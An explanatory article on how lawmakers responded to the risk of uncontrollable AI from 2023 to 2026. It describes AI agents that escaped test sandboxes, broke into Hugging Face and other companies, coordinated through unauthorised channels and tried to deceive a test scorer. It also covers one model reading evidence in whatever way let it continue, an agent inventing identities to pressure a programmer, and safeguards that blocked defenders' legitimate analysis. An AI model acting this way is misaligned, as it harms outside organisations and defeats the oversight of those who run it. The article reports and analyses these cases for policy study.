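# Legal responses to the risk of uncontrollable AI since ChatGPT

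## What loss of control means, and how it reached lawmakers in 2023

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere have debated what the law should do about artificial intelligence (AI) systems that their makers might be unable to control, contain or shut down. Researchers had discussed the problem for decades, but few legislators took an interest before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Proposals since then include bans on certain systems, licences before release, compulsory risk assessments and audits, duties to contain systems and to be able to switch them off, and liability for damage. Some participants in the debate think legislators should add little to existing law.

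### Basic terms

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very costly or impossible. This wording follows the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts. According to the report, three conditions would have to occur together. The system must be able to undermine control, for instance by evading monitoring or copying itself to other computers. It must also tend to use that ability. And people must deploy it where it has enough access to do damage, such as in an energy grid or on a cloud computing platform.

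The usual explanation for such a propensity is misalignment, which means that the system's goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching that location had produced identical behaviour, so the researchers could not tell from good results which one the agent had learned. Experts disagree widely about how likely such faults are to lead to a loss of control. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

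Containment means keeping an AI system inside a limited computing environment so that it cannot act on the outside world. Developers test systems in isolated environments of this kind, called sandboxes. A system that gets out of its sandbox has breached containment, but if its developer can still stop it within minutes, this is not a loss of control in the sense above.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because capability is hard to define in a statute, lawmakers usually use training compute instead, which is the number of calculations used to train the model. They write it as a power of ten, so 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros, ten times as much as 10^25. Training compute is convenient as a legal threshold because a company can estimate it before training begins, but it only indirectly measures what the model can do.

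Loss of control differs from misuse. When a fraudster has a chatbot write scam messages, the system does what a person wants, and the law can pursue the fraudster. In a loss-of-control case, the harm comes from the system's own course of action, against the wishes of the people who built or run it, so Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction. The two categories can overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less power over AI. Bengio and colleagues also set aside a slower process in which people hand so many decisions to AI that their control erodes without any system resisting them.

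### Three degrees

Official documents use the term "loss of control" for events of very different sizes. To clarify the term, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Apollo Research reviewed 130 works for their "Loss of Control Playbook". They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then distinguished three degrees of loss of control.

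- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. In one real case, an AI coding system deleted an entire production database although it had instructions to change nothing.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In a scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow.
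- Strict loss of control covers harm that is total and permanent. The example is human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. They took the figure from a 2011 US assessment of national-level emergencies and adjusted it for inflation. Eight of their 12 scenarios are bounded and four end in extinction. None falls below the line, so they conclude that researchers who write about loss of control do not mean everyday failures.

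The categories are useful, but less exact than the dollar figure makes them seem. Stix and her co-workers set out to measure how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt, but used the same estimate of economic damage for both. If two events cause equal damage, their chart therefore cannot distinguish one that ends within an hour from one that nobody can stop, a difference that is important for a law about control.

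Which of these degrees a law covers depends on how it defines loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this includes the deleted database. Stix and colleagues think the drafters are unlikely to have meant that, because the code also requires a significant impact on the EU market. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* required "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether cases where recovery was possible but very expensive would count. The 2026 wording includes those cases, so the bounded and strict degrees both count as loss of control, but deviation does not.

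### Before ChatGPT

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, had raised the worry decades earlier, but it stayed mostly among researchers. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 regulated uses of AI. It prohibited a few practices, put duties on systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and left most others largely alone. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told US senators that a large fraction of its clauses dealt with bias (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, 2023). Models without a fixed purpose fitted badly into a law organized around uses, and EU legislators added rules for them only in the final Act.

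The mood in Washington changed abruptly. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said in May 2023 that a hearing on the subject would have been impossible a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

### Spring 2023: two open letters and a hearing

The year's first major appeal was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and to make the pause public and verifiable. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not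 act quickly.

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check compliance. The protocols were meant to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. The signatories cited as legal precedent the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which say systems must not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". This is a much weaker test, since a real risk can still be reasonable. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, certification, and liability for harm that AI causes.

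The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the organisers did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. The letter had no legal force, and no leading laboratory announced a pause.

On 16 May a Senate subcommittee held the first in a planned series of hearings on rules for AI. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, began by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. According to the record of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Blumenthal wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He also wanted companies to be liable when they cause harm. He favoured restricting or even banning some uses, but his examples were commercial invasions of privacy and decisions about people's livelihoods.

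The senators' opening statements did not mention AI escaping its makers' control. Blumenthal's "biggest nightmare" was mass unemployment, and Hawley asked whether AI would resemble the printing press or the atom bomb. One of the most far-reaching ideas came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who supported licensing requirements, as the think tank CNAS (2023) noted the next day. The hearing created a public record but no obligations for the companies.

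Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leaders from Meta signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

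The sentence doesn't mention a law, a regulator or a way that AI could cause extinction. Because it is so brief, people who would have disagreed about any particular measure could easily agree to it, but their signatures are weak evidence of support for a ban or a licence. The organisers wanted to open up discussion and to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Others saw the statement as a distraction from present harms or suspected the companies of self-interest. The Los Angeles Times asked in the full headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

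### July: promises at the White House

On 21 July the Biden administration presented the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), eight promises made by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The promise most relevant to loss of control was about red-teaming, structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave. Under the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would give significant attention to whether models could copy themselves and to what models could do through tools, including controlling physical systems. The same list included biological weapons, hacking and bias. A September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), kept the clause on self-replication.

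The promises had two limits that matter for loss of control. Those that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market. The companies also promised their detailed testing regime for "major public releases", which leaves out models used only internally, even though a system that can copy itself does not need a public release to do so.

The commitments contained no penalties. The companies intended them to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the administration described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

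Four days after the announcement, Russell put the control problem to Blumenthal's subcommittee, asking how people can keep power over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are. Russell explained in written testimony why a language model might have aims that nobody gave it. Developers train such a model to imitate human writing. People write to persuade, to sell or to win office, so a system that imitates them may pick up similar goals, and nobody has a way to find out what they are. Russell gave the example of "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose and kept returning to the subject when Roose tried to change it. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts.

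The episode showed that a large company had released a system whose behaviour it had not foreseen. It is much weaker evidence that the system had lasting goals. Russell expected its aims to vary from one conversation to the next, which would not amount to a stable plan to escape human control. He argues that the danger comes from a system's competence, whether or not it is conscious, just as a chess program's skill threatens a weaker human player.

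### Executive Order 14110

Obligations followed on 30 October, when President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). It introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a broadly applicable model, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model with such abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent users from accessing them.

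For the duties themselves Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial supply for national defence. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to require companies to report:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model weights (the parameters, which anyone needs in order to run a copy), and how the company secured them;
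- the results of red-team tests, which until official guidance existed included any tests of "self-replication or propagation".

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their existence, location and total computing power.

Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For computing clusters, the main threshold was a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that capacity running at full efficiency would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they are less efficient.

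Unlike the open letters and the July promises, the order could compel a developer to act, but its reach was modest. Companies had to inform the government but did not need its approval. Until the guidance came out, they had to report the results of any tests they had conducted, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had no result to report. The order defined the models it covered by their dangerous abilities, but the interim reporting threshold was based on compute. A model that deceived its overseers therefore fell outside the reporting duty if its training had used less than 10^26 operations. The duty did begin when a company planned to train a model, so it covered the period before release, which the July testing promise had not clearly done.

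A president can rescind an executive order at any time. President Donald Trump rescinded this one on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### The Bletchley summit

Two days after Biden signed, the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They attributed the risks of frontier AI to intentional misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and accepted that these could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or not. Governments with very different views of regulation thus recognised loss of control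 as a matter for public policy.

The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies in their own countries, and meet again in 2024, but they did not agree on how to address the risks. The text expressly allows national approaches to differ, and it contains no thresholds, inspections or sanctions. The governments only encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

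One practical result was the AI Safety Institute, which Britain launched so that the state could do its own testing, as a minister reported to the UK Parliament. Another was an international review of the science, led by Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

### Proposals before lawmakers in December

On 6 December the US Senate held the eighth of its AI Insight Forums, which were discussions with invited experts. This one was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". By then lawmakers had heard a version of each of the stricter answers.

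Campaigners had also taken up licensing, which Altman had raised in his testimony. On 25 October the Future of Life Institute and the advocacy group Encode Justice had published a joint letter, "AI Licensing for a Better Future", proposing three US policies to address both present harms and later threats. Testing was furthest along, since Biden's order also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, 270 days to write red-teaming guidelines.

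Shutdown was the least developed idea. In July Russell had proposed that systems be removed from the market if they violated basic safety requirements, which assumes that someone can withdraw a system already in use. Neither the companies' commitments nor the order's reporting rules required developers to keep that ability.

Prohibition had been part of the debate since March, through the proposal that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. At the December forum, Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the control problem, argued for treating AI as an exception. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he argued that humanity should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI systems, and that the regulatory methods of the past fifty years would be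 inadequate for them. If he is right about the loss of control, a duty to report test results would not address the problem. Congress enacted none of these proposals in 2023.

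## How political attention faded in 2024 and returned with the escapes of 2026

With Congress inactive, the most ambitious bill of 2024 came from California. SB 1047, written by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In a passage quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security. On its face, this was an argument for a broader law, but the one he signed a year later was milder, because Wiener had softened it to overcome industry resistance. Since 1 January 2026 it has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them.

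After taking office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, ending the companies' reporting duties. According to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), his administration wanted to speed up American innovation and leave the industry alone. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the leading laboratories wanted complicated safety rules that only they could comply with, to keep out younger competitors. He accused Anthropic in particular of "fearmongering".

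That suspicion had some basis, since OpenAI's chief executive had called for licensing in 2023 and small companies would find it harder than large ones to get a licence. But it concerns the companies' motives, and a danger can be real even if companies profit from warning about it.

Other governments' priorities shifted as well. The summit series that began at Bletchley Park moved to Paris in February 2025 as the AI Action Summit, where Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. That month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned voluntary promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds, according to a Future of Life Institute assessment reported by KQED.

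### Spring 2026: concern returns through cybersecurity

In April 2026 Anthropic presented Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Kahn and Forlini date the change in Washington to this release, which alarmed national security officials and financial regulators who feared attacks on banks. In early June Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to let the government test new models for 30 days before release. The order stated explicitly that nothing in it should be read as creating mandatory licensing.

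Within days the government went further than the order suggested, imposing export controls on Mythos and its public version, Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own employees, until the government lifted the controls two weeks later. OpenAI held back its new model GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request and made it widely available on 9 July.

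These measures mainly addressed misuse. An incident in April had hinted at the control problem, when a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. According to KQED, the model did so and then worked out a route to the wider internet. This is weak evidence of a tendency to escape, since the researcher had asked the model to break out, but the model did more than it was asked to do.

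### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. (An agent is a running copy of a model that uses software tools to carry out a task.) The company did not yet know whose model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

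OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of tests that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In each task an agent has to break into a given program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents' instructions to hack applied only inside the test.

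OpenAI's final account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that two models took part. An internal research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general release the same week, played a smaller part. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that examined the agents' records at OpenAI's invitation, put Sol's share at roughly 5 percent of the activity (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

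The trouble had begun weeks earlier. OpenAI's post and the accompanying technical report give these dates:

- On 26 May agents in training obtained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. Around that time an internal team noticed such access, and also saw an agent leaving messages for others.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.
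- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July agents again left the test environment and reached the internet.
- From 11 to 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- On 19 July an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. By then agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters.
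- On 20 July OpenAI connected the activity with the break-in and informed Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected the attack first and stopped it on its own systems. Its security software uses language models to separate real threats from routine signals. OpenAI said in its statement of 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the intrusion had ended six days earlier. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

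OpenAI was not running its monitors of models' written reasoning on these tests. The company later calculated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate is optimistic, because OpenAI refined its monitoring methods knowing about the incident. The June alert is more troubling because staff investigated what a monitor had found and let the run continue. They could have stopped the agents but did not recognise that they needed to.

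#### Scale and harm

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI says the attack breached 41 production servers and four private code repositories. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and 700 of them joined the attack.

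The known harm was small for such a deep intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did copy some private test data into a public dataset, and the agents also used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials.

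The agents did little damage even though they had obtained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems. Their task was narrow, and one of the Hugging Face employees who reconstructed the attack told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result. Agents with the same access and a different task could have done much more harm.

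#### Why the agents did it

At first OpenAI explained that the models had been looking for solutions to the test. But later investigations found that within about four hours of making contact, agents had worked out a general way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the automatic scorer would reject flags obtained by cheating. They spent most of their later effort, including much of the attack on Hugging Face, learning how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. In fact, OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the break-in could not have improved any score.

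The difficulty of the tasks also contributed. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, and that some turned to riskier methods as they reasoned for longer.

Some agents wrote that the hacking was unethical and took no further part. Another noted that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then went ahead after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Greenblatt reports that agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. The records support a finding of misalignment, because the agents' conduct conflicted with what OpenAI intended and some noted this in their reasoning. The records don't show that the agents had a lasting aim to escape human control.

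METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of the safeguards and the full extent of the breach, so the public depends on the two companies' own accounts for those points.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The description is fair, because the agents breached containment and acted for days without anyone at OpenAI directing them, but the company could still shut the runs down once it understood what was happening.

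### Other laboratories check their tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. Its report of 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents, spanning six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Meta confirmed an incident on 6 August, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reports that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, entered one company's systems and changed them. In September Google confirmed that Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May, apparently without retrieving any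 information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026).

Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used tests from the security firm Irregular, and a faulty configuration had left the internet open, so their models did not have to defeat a barrier to get online. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the laboratories about the problem in late July. The public learned of Google's case about seven weeks after the company did.

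Britain's AISI had its own incident from 25 to 28 July. This was not an escape either, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert.

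An open connection explains how a model reached the internet, but not what it did there. In July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the test instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access and it had therefore mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had withdrawn that explanation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record of its attack, each time with stronger signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and called the model's conduct reckless.

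In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer Claude models. It is uncertain how far these rates apply outside a simulation. All the real incidents happened in hacking tests with protective filters switched off, so they are a poor guide to how often a commercial product would behave this way. They are better evidence about the laboratories' oversight. Anthropic did not notice the January incident for about seven months, and looked for such cases only because OpenAI had reported one.

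### The political response

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, was among the first in Congress to respond to OpenAI's disclosure. He called for regular independent safety tests, mandatory disclosure of security incidents, and international cooperation. Testing was voluntary under the June order, and no federal rule required a laboratory to tell the public that a model had escaped.

Kahn and Forlini found both alarm and caution among the people they interviewed the day after the disclosure. Connor Leahy, US director of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, said that contacts in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, doubted that the incident would bring about regulation by itself, but thought it mattered more because it came so soon after Mythos. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that there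 would have been an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company.

Members of Congress also sent Anthropic a follow-up letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, in which they called the company's unwillingness to provide information they had requested "deeply concerning". They asked it to commit to a full timeline, the results of its experiments and METR's findings, with a date for publication. The lawmakers were asking about break-ins at other firms and depended on what Anthropic chose to tell them.

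The attack also strengthened an argument for fewer restrictions. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with leading American models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such limits. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted US policy to support competitive American open models. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models instead, and argued that a state which does so takes on a duty to defend the organisations that can no longer use them to protect themselves.

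The laboratories themselves began to talk about slowing down. No leading laboratory had announced a pause after the open letter of March 2023, but OpenAI now paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It set its own conditions for resuming, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. In September Anthropic declared its support for "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", though its position depended on other developers also agreeing to slow down.

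## The case for banning systems that humans cannot control

A company that stops alone falls behind its competitors, which helps to explain why Anthropic made its support for slowing down depend on other developers. A law could solve this problem, at least within one country, by binding every developer. But advocates of a ban would want one even if developers were not competing. They argue that nobody knows how to control an AI system that is more capable than people, and that a mistake with such a system could be impossible to undo. They conclude that the law should forbid anyone to build one, at least until somebody has shown that people can control it.

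### The argument

The claim about control rests on the point, illustrated by the coin experiment, that developers cannot tell from good behaviour in training which goals a system has learned. If a weak system has learned the wrong goal, they can find and correct the problem later. A system better than its developers at planning and hacking might hide the wrong goal during testing and resist correction afterwards.

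Ordinary safety law depends on being able to learn from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and regulators change the rules. Courts order compensation, and the prospect of paying it makes companies more careful. This works only if people can still respond after the accident. If a superintelligent system killed everyone or permanently took control, no court could hear the case, so the law would have to intervene before the system existed.

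MIRI's head told senators in 2023 that existing regulatory methods would be inadequate, and the organization is closely associated with the starkest version of this argument. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from that claim and contains a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until adequate safeguards exist.

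The case for a ban does not require certainty, however. The same proposal considers what governments should do if the chance of extinction were "only" 10 percent. Few people would board an aircraft with a 10 percent chance of crashing, and in this case the risk would also fall on people who never agreed to take it. The argument's weak point is the 10 percent figure, which comes from expert judgement. Other experts put the risk far lower, so the argument is only as strong as one's reasons for thinking that the danger is substantial.

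Advocates want to ban development as well as release, because a ban on release alone could come too late. The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, since most of the activity came from an internal research model that a law on released products would not have covered. The attack is weaker evidence that people could not control a superintelligence, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down.

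In Britain, supporters of a ban have presented it as a matter of national sovereignty. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes one of them warning of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that nobody commands and that could seize critical infrastructure. This argument may appeal to politicians who have little interest in regulating business, because it treats an uncontrollable system much like a hostile foreign force. The campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that there were bills in both Britain and the United States by September 2026.

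### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It proposes banning the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

Hinton, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the call for a ban on AI superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the signatories. The signatories agree on very little else, which suggests that the idea appeals across political camps. But like the one-sentence warning of 2023, the text is short enough to avoid most of the questions that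 could divide them. It specifies neither penalties nor who would decide whether its conditions have been met.

The requirement of scientific consensus shifts the burden of proof. Under most product laws, a regulator has to show that something is dangerous before removing it from the market, whereas this ban would stay until scientists broadly agreed that the technology was safe. Experts now disagree so widely that this could take a very long time. The public's consent is a separate matter. Even if every scientist were satisfied that a superintelligence would obey its owners, people might still refuse it because they feared for their jobs or distrusted the owners.

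The 2023 letter called for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Statement proposes a ban that would leave most AI research alone but has no end date.

### A moratorium on data centers

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, quoted the Statement in the findings of his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. The bill defines these as sites that are used to develop or operate AI models at scale, or that have a capacity above 20 megawatts and the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

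The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws meeting a long list of conditions and had expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth with the public, protect household electricity bills, and give local communities a veto over new sites. From the day the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have to block exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. This export ban would not end with the moratorium.

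The bill is poorly targeted as a response to loss of control. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centers. Only the government approval condition has much to do with control, and even a developer that had completely solved the control problem would still have to wait for Congress to settle the question of jobs. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

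Sanders later proposed a bill on the systems themselves, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538.

In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors rely heavily on the events of the summer. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that their models hacked other companies. They treat all three as cases of AI escaping human control, although Anthropic's and Meta's models went online through a connection that was open by mistake.

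The sponsors also remind the companies of their own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their systems outgrew the available safeguards, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors say none of them had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused part of its training after the attack. But OpenAI had set its own conditions for resuming, and the sponsors want the government to make that decision.

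#### "Match" or "exceed"

The Act defines artificial superintelligence in two ways and bans any system that meets either definition. One definition is a test of general ability, and its wording changed in September. Sanders and Casar's summary from the time of the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so.

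The bill as introduced set a higher threshold, requiring a system to exceed human performance, where the earlier summary had said "match". The sponsors' new release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The Associated Press, which received the bill before other news outlets, also reported "exceeds", in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House bill in equivalent terms.

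The earlier wording would have outlawed systems as good as a competent person at many kinds of work, which several companies are openly trying to build. Under the later wording, a system would not meet the ability threshold for a ban until it surpassed people in most fields. That threshold is still lower than those in the other proposals. The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and Bloomberg Government describes the target of the Statement as AI vastly more capable than humans.

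The other definition covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A system that is exceptionally good at designing viruses could meet this definition even if it isn't good at most other things. The early summary also mentioned "undermining" the government, which is much vaguer and could have included a system that produces effective propaganda. The sponsors' later release mentions only overthrowing the government.

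Neither definition depends on whether people can control the system. Sanders describes the bill as a ban on systems that humanity cannot fully control, but its permanent ban would also cover a superintelligence that people could control. The Act thus goes further than the Statement, which would allow superintelligence once scientists and the public were satisfied. Defining the ban by capability is practical because inspectors can measure what a system can do more easily than whether it will stay under control. This definition also fits Casar's concern about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans", a danger that better control would not remove.

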